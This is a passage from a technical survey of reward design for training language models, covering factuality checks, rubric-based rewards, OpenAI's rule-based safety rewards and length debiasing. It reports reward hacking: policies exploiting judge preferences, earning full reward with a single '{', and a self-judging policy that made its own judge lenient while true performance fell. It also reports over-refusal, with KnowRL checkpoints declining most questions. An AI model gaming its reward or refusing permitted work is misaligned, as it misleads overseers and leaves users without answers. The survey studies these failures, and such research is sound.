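| Average of ten general benchmarks | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The two rewards did almost equally well on long answers. They differed on short questions and in their effect on helpfulness, which an LLM judge scored on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

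Under the all-or-nothing reward, the average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so most of the lost claims were errors. Answers on AlpacaEval also became shorter without losing many comparisons. The model trained on the graded reward tended to write more general statements that are hard to get wrong but tell the reader little.

On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward declined to answer 55.2% of the time. When it did answer, it was right 40.2% of the time, up from 22.3% before training. When the prompt required a guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, almost the same as the original 20.2%, so training had not erased the answers from the model.

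The reward itself does not encourage this restraint. "I don't know" always earns 1 because it contradicts nothing, while an attempt earns 1 only if it is right. Longer answers are also more likely to fail. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with two claims passes about 90% of the time and one with ten claims only about 60%. A policy that only maximised the reward would refuse every question or say almost nothing.

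The KL penalty, a second term in the training objective, prevents this. It lowers the objective as the policy's output probabilities move away from the original model's, so the policy can gain reward with the smallest penalty by dropping the doubtful parts and leaving the rest alone. When Chen, Asai and colleagues compared penalty strengths, a coefficient of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers and a lower AlpacaEval score, and raising it to 0.003 prevented both. Their main 8B run used 0.001 without this problem, so the right value apparently depends on the model.

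They also tested which part of the design mattered:

- Turning VeriScore into a pass or fail at a threshold of 0.5 still hurt helpfulness.
- Rewarding the share of claims without a contradiction led to true but less relevant statements.
- Letting the same verifier give a factuality rating from 0 to 10 led the policy to exploit the verifier's taste for certain styles.

Judging the answer as a whole and giving no partial credit were both necessary.

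The comparison is less fair to graded rewards than it looks because the graded baseline, as the researchers describe it, scored only claims and had no judge of relevance. In the Meta study, adding such a judge raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. The graded reward also did less harm with Qwen3-4B, lowering its AlpacaEval score from 41.7 to 38.4.

Another baseline used an LLM judge of overall quality as the only reward. It raised the rate of wrong claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting the factual error in an answer raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on its ten-point scale.

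### Repeating the experiments

Later studies found smaller gains from both rewards. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained four models with each reward and scored them by F1 on five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Graded reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
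| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The graded and all-or-nothing rewards differed by less than a point for every model. Neither helped the two smaller Qwen models, the ones Chen, Asai and colleagues had used. The different metric does not explain this. Cutting a biography from 30 claims to 13.6 while keeping the correct ones should raise F1 from about 0.35 to 0.51 if $K$ is 20, but the 8B model's biography score went from 39.9 to 40.1 in the rerun. Luo and colleagues ran these rewards as baselines for their own method and may have tuned them less carefully.

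One method uses fact checks to build training examples rather than to compute a reward. VeriScore rates each step of the model's reasoning, a label marks the step as reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 rewrites the final answer to rest only on the reliable steps. The model then learns to produce the labels and the cautious answer itself. With this training, Qwen3-14B rose to 73.1 and Llama-3.1-8B to 71.8. Models trained to abstain scored far lower (30.2 for Qwen3-8B) because a refusal omits the true claims along with the false ones.

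In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues reported that they had independently tried to reproduce five factuality methods, including FLAME and the Meta reward, and that none reproduced in full. They also used each method to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on the same four datasets. Apart from an artifact of one method's one-sentence answers, the only significant improvement over the original model was 0.017 in F1, for the Meta reward on biographies after they removed irrelevant claims. This improvement disappeared when they changed $K$ from 20 to 23.

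The rerun is weak evidence about the Meta reward because it took only 400 training steps, 11% of the original number, and updated only a small set of added weights. Precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with the 21.2 points the Meta team reported. The researchers who ran it say that it tests the effect of using a tenth of the training budget, not the method.

The analysis of the reward is more informative, because it does not depend on the length of training. One prompt asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model said it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. The answer earned 0.93 for precision, close to the maximum, and the relevance term could have added at most 0.1. About two fifths of all long answers contained such filler, including answers from methods with other rewards. The rerun therefore does not show that this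 reward caused the filler. But the reward rose with the amount of filler, and longer training could reinforce that pattern.

The same study contains the clearest case of training that makes a model decline too often. KnowRL, a 2026 method for short questions, gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. With a probability $p$ of being right, an attempt scores $3p-1$ on average, so declining scores higher whenever $p$ is below two thirds. With the learning rate in the released code, the policy ended up refusing at least 97% of questions. With the lower rate in the paper and a preliminary supervised stage, it refused about 0.2%. KnowRL's published checkpoint declined 93% of 500 questions and answered two correctly, whereas the model it was trained from declined 10.2% and answered nine correctly. Reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the metric excludes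 refusals.

### Claims that the search can't settle

Suppose the painter's biography says that her sister taught at a village school, and no web page mentions the sister. VeriScore labels the claim unsupported, as it would a false one, so a reward for support discourages true statements about poorly documented subjects. The contradiction check passes the claim whether it is true or invented, so a reward for avoiding contradictions does not penalize fabrications that are too obscure to refute.

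The first of these errors is common. In the audit of 300 claims, Amatya and colleagues compared VeriScore's verdicts with the labels their two annotators agreed on. VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Judging support is hard for people too, and the annotators agreed on only 78% of claims.

The choice of source matters even more. Checking the untrained model's biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web results lowered precision from 35% to 14%. Switching sources also changed the ranking of the training methods. The article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported, so a training run that checks against a narrow source would penalise many true claims.

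The second error is harder to measure. Before training, Chen, Asai and colleagues collected up to ten web pages per question by searching with a reference answer, and discarded questions with fewer than three pages. These pages cover what the reference answer says, so they may contain no evidence about an invented detail on some other point. The policy made little use of this gap, since the rate of wrong claims still fell by more than a third in a final test that counted a claim as correct only if evidence supported it.

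If none of the retrieved pages is relevant, every answer to a question passes the contradiction check and the model learns nothing from that question under GRPO, which wastes computation but does no harm. *FARCA* (2026) accounts for uneven evidence by weighting each fact's score by its reliability before averaging. It scores the model's reasoning this way and adds the result to separate rewards for the final answer and the format.

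### The cost of checking

An answer with forty claims needs forty searches and forty verdicts. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, according to the Meta team. One pass over 4,000 questions with four answers each produces 16,000 answers, which would take 22 days to check one after another. Having people check them would cost $64,000, at the $4 per answer that Min and colleagues estimated in 2023.

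The Meta team ran all the searches and verdicts for an answer in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds, or about 20 seconds for the four answers to one question. Fact checking used 32 H100 processors, in addition to the 40 used for training the policy and generating answers. The contradiction check needs one reading of the whole answer and no live search, since the pages are already stored. Chen, Asai and colleagues measured its throughput at two to four times that of VeriScore, depending on answer length.

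Preparing the facts in advance also saves time. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes a factual checklist for each question before training starts. During training, it adds a length penalty and a preference reward model meant to keep answers readable and appealing.

### Agreeing with a source and being true

All of these methods compare an answer with documents, which can be wrong, outdated or misleading. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between faithful answers, which agree with the supporting documents, and correct answers, which are true. Its opening example is the question of when George Orwell wrote *1984*. The document says the novel was published in 1949, and the answer says Orwell wrote it that year, but he wrote it in 1948. A careful verifier could still catch this error, because the document only gives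 the publication date.

In another of their cases, a user asks what a seller owes for refusing to deliver goods. According to the retrieved page, China's E-Commerce Law requires compensation of three to ten times the payment, and the answer repeats this. The law contains no such ratio, but a fact-checker that retrieved this page would mark the claim as supported. A correct claim can also lack support, as when an answer gives the right number of calories in a ham sausage but no document mentions it.

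To train a reward model that can tell these cases apart, the researchers took 2,133 questions from Tencent's search engine, with 8,648 answers containing 93,322 sentences. One annotator marked whether each sentence was faithful to the documents. Another, who could consult other sources, marked whether it was true and explained why. About 13% of the sentences were false. The reward model learned to judge each sentence's faithfulness, then give a reason, then judge its correctness.

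The reward model remained poor at finding errors. Its F1 score for detecting false sentences (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.345, compared with 0.319 for a model trained on the correctness labels alone. It picked out the worst of four answers 36.9% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. The faithfulness step helped a little, but recognizing that a source is wrong requires knowledge from outside that source, and the reward model has only what it learned in training.

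Ma and colleagues then used this reward model, alone and together with a preference model, to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The preference model compared each answer with one the reward model had rated fully correct. It was meant to capture usefulness, such as whether an answer contains enough information, so it measured content as well as presentation. GPT-4.1 graded the answers to 94 hard questions from the search engine and 100 easier ones from a public dataset.

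| Training reward | Fully correct, hard (of 94) | Correct sentences, hard | Fully correct, easier (of 100) | Correct sentences, easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 88.8% | 66 | 90.8% |
| Correctness | 50 | 88.8% | 84 | 89.5% |
| Preference | 53 | 86.7% | 76 | 91.8% |
| Both | 59 | 91.6% | 86 | 94.9% |

On the hard questions, training on correctness alone barely changed correctness, which is unsurprising because the reward model misses so many errors. Training on the preference reward alone produced more flawless answers to those questions but a lower share of correct sentences overall. With so few questions and a single grader, gaps of two or three answers mean little. Combining the two rewards gave the best results on all four measures, and GPT-4.1 also rated the resulting answers the most useful on both sets.

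## What can rubrics and written rules score?

A written criterion can score any quality that someone can state in advance and a judge can recognise in an answer. For example, a doctor who asks how to treat a patient wants true statements, but also a safe dose, a warning about the main risk and an explanation that is easy to follow. Developers can write each of these as a requirement and have a language model decide whether an answer meets it. The resulting score measures substance, presentation or both, depending on the requirements.

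### Programmed rules, judged rules and rubrics

Researchers use similar names for three kinds of reward that go wrong in different ways.

| Kind | Example | Who decides | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed rule | The answer has at most 100 words | A script | Any prompt that states the limit |
| Judged rule | A refusal contains no judgmental language | A language model | Every prompt of one type |
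| Rubric | The answer recommends about 150 units of the drug over four hours | Usually a language model | One prompt |

A script gives the same answer the same score every time, and its mistakes come from how the programmer coded the rule. A language model grader can also misread the answer. A rubric adds the risk that its author chose the wrong items for that prompt. Researchers use the term "rule-based" for both scripts and language model graders. In work on maths, it usually refers to a program that compares answers, while OpenAI's "rule-based rewards" for safety rely on a language model's judgement.

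### Scoring one medical answer

The usual formula for a rubric is a weighted average. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study from the data company Scale AI, write it as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $k$ is the number of items, $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$, and $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if the judge finds that answer $y$ meets the item and 0 otherwise.

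One of their training questions concerns a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula multiplies his base deficit (40 mEq/L) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 mEq. The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid overcorrection can cause harm.

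The table applies four of the rubric's seven items to three invented answers. Answer A gives the formula, the smaller dose and the reason for it, but skips the arithmetic. Answer B works out 780 mEq step by step and recommends giving all of it. Answer C consists only of the sentence "Give about 150 mEq over four hours."

| Item | Concerns | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | Substance | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
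| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Substance | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Substance | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation step by step | Mainly presentation | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | | 17 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

B recommends five times the reference dose but scores higher than C, which gives the correct dose. If the three answers formed a GRPO group, the advantages of A, B and C would be +1.34, −0.27 and −1.07, so the update would push hardest against C, the short correct answer. A weight above 8 on the dose item would put C ahead of B, but the rubric's author would have to foresee the problem to set that weight.

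In their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the individual weights with a single weight for each label: 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid. With those weights, B would score 0.50 and C would still score 0.29.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards for safety

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI combined a preference score with scores for how well replies followed written rules. They wanted a chat model to refuse unsafe requests in a set manner and to answer harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Human comparisons had taught such distinctions poorly. When ranking replies about self-harm, for example, some annotators favoured those that gave a US hotline number, which does not help users in other countries.

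The method starts from a written policy under which the model should refuse some kinds of request with a brief apology, decline others with empathy (for instance, when a user mentions suicide), and comply with the rest. Computing the reward then takes four steps.

1. The researchers break the policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "contains judgmental language" or "complies with at least part of the request".
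2. A language model grades each proposition. The reward uses the probability it gives to "yes", not just its verdict.
3. Rules rank combinations of propositions. For a request the model should refuse, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above an answer with the forbidden content. The propositions also combine into five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed", whose probabilities serve as further inputs.
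4. A linear function turns these inputs into one number, which is added to the score of an ordinary reward model.

With $\phi_i$ for the inputs and $w_i$ for their weights, the total reward for answer $c$ to prompt $p$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \phi_i(p,c)$$

Nobody sets these weights by hand in the main version. The researchers took about 6,700 prompts and had a model write four answers to each: one ideal, two flawed and one unacceptable. They then chose the weights to minimise a hinge loss, averaged over all pairs in which the policy ranks answer $c_a$ above answer $c_b$:

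$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big)$$

The loss on a pair is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point in total reward. If the reward model scores detailed criminal advice three points above a polite refusal, the rules must favour the refusal by at least four points to bring the loss to zero. Fitting the weights this way accounts for the reward model's scale and, with about 20 inputs per response type, takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Humans labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

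The reward model was trained on comparisons in which annotators ranked answers by helpfulness alone, and the prompts included no unsafe requests. Its score therefore measured correctness and presentation together. The rules covered forbidden content, needless refusals and the tone of a refusal. This differs from combining a correctness check with a presentation score, because the rules covered part of the presentation and the preference score measured much of the correctness.

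Mu and colleagues compared three large models with different safety training. Team members graded the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Plus human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Plus rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

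F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns. The rule-trained model clearly scores higher on F1 than the model trained on human safety data. Its lead over the helpfulness-only model is 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.8 and 0.7, so it could be chance. A larger test, on 790 unsafe prompts from real users, gives better evidence of a safety gain. Llama Guard 2, a Meta safety classifier not used in the training, rated 85.7% of the helpfulness-only model's answers safe, 95.2% of the rule-trained model's, and 98.8% of those from the model trained on human safety data.

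The human-data baseline also shows how preference data can fail to convey an instruction. Its first version refused every safe request in the evaluation. Annotators had followed their guidelines, but only a third of the safe prompts included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers. The team had to insert bad refusals by hand. With written rules, the grader penalises any unnecessary refusal that appears in training.

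The preference score was still useful. When the researchers trained on safety-related prompts with the rules alone, the model refused slightly more safe requests.

Mu and colleagues expected the method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay. They suggested using rules for points like "no slang" and human preferences for overall coherence. Later researchers kept the yes-or-no statements but replaced the short fixed list with criteria for each prompt. HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, has about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians.

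### Rubrics as the training reward

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics, previously a tool for evaluation, to train a model. Two OpenAI models wrote the rubrics, GPT-4o for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini for about 20,000 science questions. Both had a reference answer to each question, and the rubrics averaged 7.5 items. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them against the rubric. In the main baseline, GPT-4o-mini rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

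In relative terms, the best rubric reward beat that baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, instead of using the weighted average. The judge could therefore consider an error that no item mentioned, or let one serious failure outweigh several minor successes. Separate verdicts are easier to inspect, but the result suggests that adding them up with a formula loses some information.

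The HealthBench gain calls for some caution because GPT-4o-mini judged responses in both training and testing. If the policy had learned to exploit that judge's weaknesses, its test score would have risen too. GPQA-Diamond has fixed answers, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that the policy improved.

### Who writes the items?

To compare rubrics written by different authors, Gunjal and colleagues trained the policy on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and tested it on 1,000 others.

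| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

When a model was given a good reference answer, it wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians' own. Without one, its rubrics did no better than comparing each answer directly with the reference. Much of the value therefore came from the expert knowledge in the reference answer, which a model could turn into a checklist but could not supply itself. If the reference for the bicarbonate question gave a wrong dose, the rubric would reward answers that gave the same dose.

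The choice of items also mattered more than their weights. In another set of runs, full rubrics scored 37.2% and rubrics with only the essential items scored 34.9%. Removing the importance labels from the full rubrics raised the score to 38.8%, while removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

### Turning human comments into criteria

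People often explain what they like about an answer, but a preference label omits those reasons. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA study of reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback, recovers them from written comments. The study started from 40,821 prompts, each with two answers and up to three comments per answer. A language model extracted principles from each comment, marked yes or no for whether the answer met each one, and quoted the supporting words. For instance, a complaint about uncommented code becomes "includes inline comments: no".

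The researchers dropped verdicts of "partially" and kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same answer had expressed a similar one. This cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. The most common principles were clarity, accuracy and relevance. Three volunteers checked 126 of the extractions, and a majority agreed with 88.9% of them. The strict filter reduces noise but also removes any sound criticism that only one annotator made.

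Wang and colleagues then trained a reward model to answer "yes" or "no" when given a prompt, an answer and a principle. Its score is

$$R = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

They compared it with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
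| Bradley–Terry | 89.2% | 82.0% | 64.2% |
| Principle chosen for each test category | 85.5% | 84.9% | 80.5% |
| Principle always "accuracy of information" | 85.3% | 84.3% | 79.6% |

Naming the quality to be judged removed most of the gap between easy and hard comparisons. The new model has some advantage over the Bradley–Terry model because it is given a suitable principle for each category, but the last row shows that this advantage explains little of the gain on hard comparisons.

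There is less evidence on presentation. On PrincipleBench, a set of 487 human-labelled comparisons that Wang and colleagues built to test individual qualities, the new model scored 90.6% on clarity and the Bradley–Terry model 84.4%. These percentages fit a set of 32 pairs, so the models probably differ by only two. A second version of the new model, which reasons before it answers, did better on RM-Bench but worse on PrincipleBench, where its clarity score was 84.4% and its overall score was 83.8%, down from 91.6%. The researchers suspect that reasoning models give too much weight to correctness, even when the question is about something else, because they are trained so heavily on maths and code.

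That reasoning version served as the reward for training Qwen3-32B, with one principle per prompt. The policy's score on Arena-Hard v2, where an LLM judge compares answers to difficult requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with this reward and to 47.5 with the Bradley–Terry model. The principles may not account for the whole difference, since only the first reward model reasons before scoring.

### How reliable are the judges?

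Mu and colleagues compared four graders' answers with labels they had assigned themselves. A grader about the size of GPT-4 matched the labels on 93.6% of propositions, and three smaller ones matched on 74.8%, 68.1% and 43.8%. The researchers had tuned the grading instructions on the same labels, so even the highest figure may be too high.

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether judge models scored a practitioner-approved medical answer above a deliberately damaged copy. Judges of every size were more accurate with the rubric, and small ones improved most. Detecting deliberate damage is a narrower skill than agreeing with doctors about answers written by the model being trained.

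*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Cohere, measured judges on prompts containing requirements that a script can check, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. The researchers left the scripts out of training. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist, mostly of five to eight items, and a language model judged each item. The reward was the share of items the judge accepted. The researchers then used the scripts to evaluate both the judge and the trained policy independently.

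On the policy's initial answers, the smaller of two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, accepted 87.3% of the requirements that an answer met and 28.3% of those it failed. If a share $s$ of the items is truly met, the expected reward is

$$0.283 + 0.590\,s$$

An answer that meets every item earns 0.87 on average, one that meets two items out of three earns 0.68, and one that meets none earns 0.28. The scores rank the answers in the right order but fall within a compressed range.

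Averaging also reduces random error. A single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of at most 1/4, and the average of $K$ independent verdicts has a variance of at most $1/(4K)$. With six items, the standard deviation falls from at most 0.5 to at most about 0.2. In practice, a judge's errors on the same answer are partly correlated, so the benefit is smaller. However, partial credit rewards incomplete answers even when the judge makes no mistakes.

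Training results fit this account. The policy, Command R7B, started at 73.9% on IFEval, a benchmark of script-checkable instructions.

| Judge | Checklist reward | One verdict on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0% | 85.6% |

Splitting the judgement into items helped the weaker judge and made little difference to the stronger one. Training directly on the scripts gave 88.9%.

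Dash and colleagues also measured the effects of judge errors and checklist errors separately, in shorter runs with the larger judge. Training with DeepSeek-R1's checklists gave 84.0%. Replacing them with the true list of requirements raised this to 86.6%, and also replacing the judge with scripts raised it to 87.2%. Poor checklist items lowered the result by 2.6 points, and the judge's mistakes by only 0.6. This holds for a strong judge and simple requirements. When the untrained policy served as the judge, training brought no improvement.

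### Qualities outside the rubric

The weighted average does not penalize a false statement that no item covers. An answer to the bicarbonate question could meet all four items and then recommend a second drug that harms the patient. Adding items helps only with errors that the rubric's writer can foresee.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, measured how much a rubric misses. Before training, GPT-5 writes a rubric for each prompt, and another model turns any explicit limits on length or format into scripts. During training, a judge scores each rubric item as yes, partly or no, and separately rates the whole answer from 0 to 10. With all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward is

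$$R = \frac{s_{\text{rubric}} + s_{\text{code}} + \alpha\, s_{\text{global}}}{2 + \alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the overall rating and shrinks as training proceeds. If a prompt has no checkable limits, the code term drops out.

On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a scorer ranks the better answer first, the rubric alone scored 77.0 and the overall rating alone scored 80.0. The gap was wider on the benchmark's factuality section, at 69.4 and 76.8. Using both raised the total to 84.7, and adding the scripts raised it to 85.1. The rubric items and the overall rating evidently each caught errors that the other missed.

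Weng and colleagues then trained the same seven-billion-parameter policy with different rewards. One was a plain preference score from Skywork-Reward-V2, the strong reward model whose training labels involved a lot of fact checking.

| Reward | IFEval (instructions) | WritingBench (writing) |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork preference score | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall rating | 64.6 | 53.2 |
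| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall rating | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall rating and scripts | 69.2 | 59.3 |

For writing, the preference score did almost as well as the full combination. On IFEval, it brought no gain, while the rubric added 7.6 points and the scripts added another 3.5 on top of both judged scores. On IFBench, a second benchmark of exact instructions, the preference score raised the policy from 13.4 to 17.9, close to the rubric's 18.9, and the full combination reached 21.3. The rubric therefore beat a good preference model only on explicit requirements, by a margin that varied a lot between the two benchmarks. All the rubrics came from a single template, so better ones might do more.

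### Gaming a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is a special case of rubric training, with one item, scored by a verifier. The same formula also covers items scored by a language model, but that does not make the model's scores as reliable as a unit test. A policy can get credit for a judged item by meeting it or by writing something the judge wrongly accepts.

The clearest failure occurred when Dash and colleagues let the policy grade its own answers. The same parameters produced both the answers and the verdicts, so an update could raise the reward by making the judge more lenient. Over time, the judge came to output yes for nearly everything. The measured reward rose while the policy's true score on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. To stabilise training, the researchers kept training the judge on correctly labelled examples, added recent answers on which its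 repeated verdicts agreed, and penalised yes verdicts on answers that had failed some item. The best stabilised run reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a gain of about three points.

With a separate judge, the policy can no longer change the verdicts directly. It can still learn to exploit the judge's errors, as Huang and colleagues' maths policy did when it earned full reward with a single "{". A judge that accepts 28% of unmet requirements offers many opportunities for this. In Dash and colleagues' runs with separate judges, however, the scripts confirmed gains of 10 to 11 points over 500 steps, so the policy was mostly learning to meet the requirements. Medical advice has no such scripts, so a developer who wants the same assurance needs experts, or at least a different judge, to grade the trained model's answers.

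## Can a preference score be confined to presentation?

A preference score can be only partly confined to presentation. Developers can make it depend less on correctness, or less on a surface feature such as length, but each method removes only differences that someone has measured. Any other difference in substance can still affect the score. In some answers, the wording also determines what the reader will believe or do, so their presentation and substance can't be fully separated even in principle.

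### Comparing answers that are equally correct

The most direct method is to run the verifier first and collect preferences only between answers that both passed. In the simple reward model $R = a \cdot \text{correctness} + b \cdot \text{style}$, the gap that enters the Bradley–Terry loss is

$$R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r) = a\,\Delta\text{correctness} + b\,\Delta\text{style}$$

If the two answers in every pair are equally correct, the first term is zero and training on this loss can only change $b$. For example, if both programs in a pair work, a rater can't prefer one because it works.

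However, the verifier matches the pairs only on what it tests. Suppose two functions that compute the median both pass tests that use only lists of odd length, but one fails on lists of even length. A careful programmer will prefer the one that always works, so her label carries information about correctness. Likewise, two maths solutions can reach the same final answer even though one contains a false step.

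Matching also leaves $a$ untrained rather than setting it to zero. A reward model starts as a language model that already has internal features related to truth and error, and training on matched pairs doesn't teach it to ignore them. Training it to ignore correctness would take pairs in which raters who have agreed to disregard errors prefer a well-presented wrong answer to a clumsy right one. A reward model trained only on passing answers may also score failing ones erratically, so its score is safest to use on answers that pass.

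### Asking about one quality at a time

Developers can also ask raters which answer is clearer or better organised, instead of which is better overall. Raters then no longer have to decide how to weigh clarity against accuracy. NVIDIA's work on named principles suggests that this helps, since its reward model was misled by style much less when the question named accuracy.

But a rater's impression of one quality can affect their rating of another. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. Presentation affected judgements of correctness in those studies, and the reverse is also likely, because a rater who notices a false step may reasonably find the explanation harder to follow. The NVIDIA researchers suspected their reasoning judge of a similar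 bias.

### Correcting for length and layout

Length is the easiest presentation feature to control because a program can count it. One option is to balance the training pairs so that the longer answer wins about half the time, as DeepSeek did with the preference pairs for R1. Another is to subtract the part of the score that length predicts:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta L(y), \qquad \beta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r,L)}{\operatorname{Var}(L)}$$

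Here $L(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer. On the data used to fit $\beta$, the corrected score has no linear relation to length. The same method works for headings or bold type, with a separate coefficient for each.

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out that the covariance keeps changing during reinforcement learning because the policy's answers change, so a coefficient fitted beforehand becomes outdated. They tried a fixed penalty per token instead, which helped but had to be tuned. They also report that earlier attempts to correct the reward model through its training data, including length balancing, either made it less accurate or left a substantial correlation with length.

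These corrections can also remove substance. In the preference data for *ODIN*, people chose the longer answer in 66% of test pairs. Length itself may have swayed them, or the longer answers may have contained more of what the user needed, and a regression can't distinguish these explanations. If a complete answer takes 300 words and an incomplete one 100, a length penalty favours the incomplete one. This may be why bias corrections have lowered accuracy on RM-Bench's easy comparisons, where the right answer has the richer style.

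### Separate outputs for length and quality

*ODIN* builds the correction into the reward model. The model has two outputs, or heads, computed from the same internal features: a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to their sum and adds the term

$$|\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. This term reaches its minimum of −1 when $r_L$ follows length perfectly and $r_Q$ has no correlation with it. A further penalty pushes the weights of the two heads towards being orthogonal, so that they rely on different features. The developers then discard $r_L$ and train the policy on $r_Q$ alone.

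The correlation between $r_Q$ and length was −0.03, and accuracy on held-out preferences fell from 70.1% for an ordinary reward model to 69.2%. Splitting the test pairs by length shows that some length bias remained.

| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

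When people preferred the shorter answer, ODIN still scored the longer one higher more often than not. One possible reason is that the added loss measures correlation across answers to many prompts, while these tests compare two answers to the same prompt. A score can have no overall correlation with length and still be higher for the longer answer in most pairs. Longer answers may also have been better in ways that $r_Q$ correctly measured.

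GPT-4 and a panel of eight students both preferred answers from policies trained with ODIN to answers of similar average length from policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. The students' guidelines listed clarity, relevance and brevity among other criteria, but the students had to make a single choice, so their judgments were still overall preferences.

ODIN removes one presentation feature from a preference score and keeps everything else, including correctness. A presentation score would need to remove correctness and keep the presentation features. In principle, a developer could train one head to predict the verifier's result, keep the other head's score uncorrelated with that result, and discard the first head. *ODIN* did not test this. The remaining head could still respond to errors that the verifier misses, and the table suggests that this method may not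 fully remove even a feature that is measured.

### Learning presentation from demonstrations

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, avoid preference ratings for presentation altogether. Their method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), takes the signal from demonstrations, which are finished answers that people have written. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell demonstrations from the policy's answers, and the policy is rewarded for answers that pass the verifier and look like demonstrations:

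$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}\{y \text{ passes}\} \cdot D(\phi(y), x)$$

$D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration. The function $\phi$ selects the discriminator's input, such as the final code without the reasoning before it. GRPO trains the policy while the discriminator continues to train alongside it.

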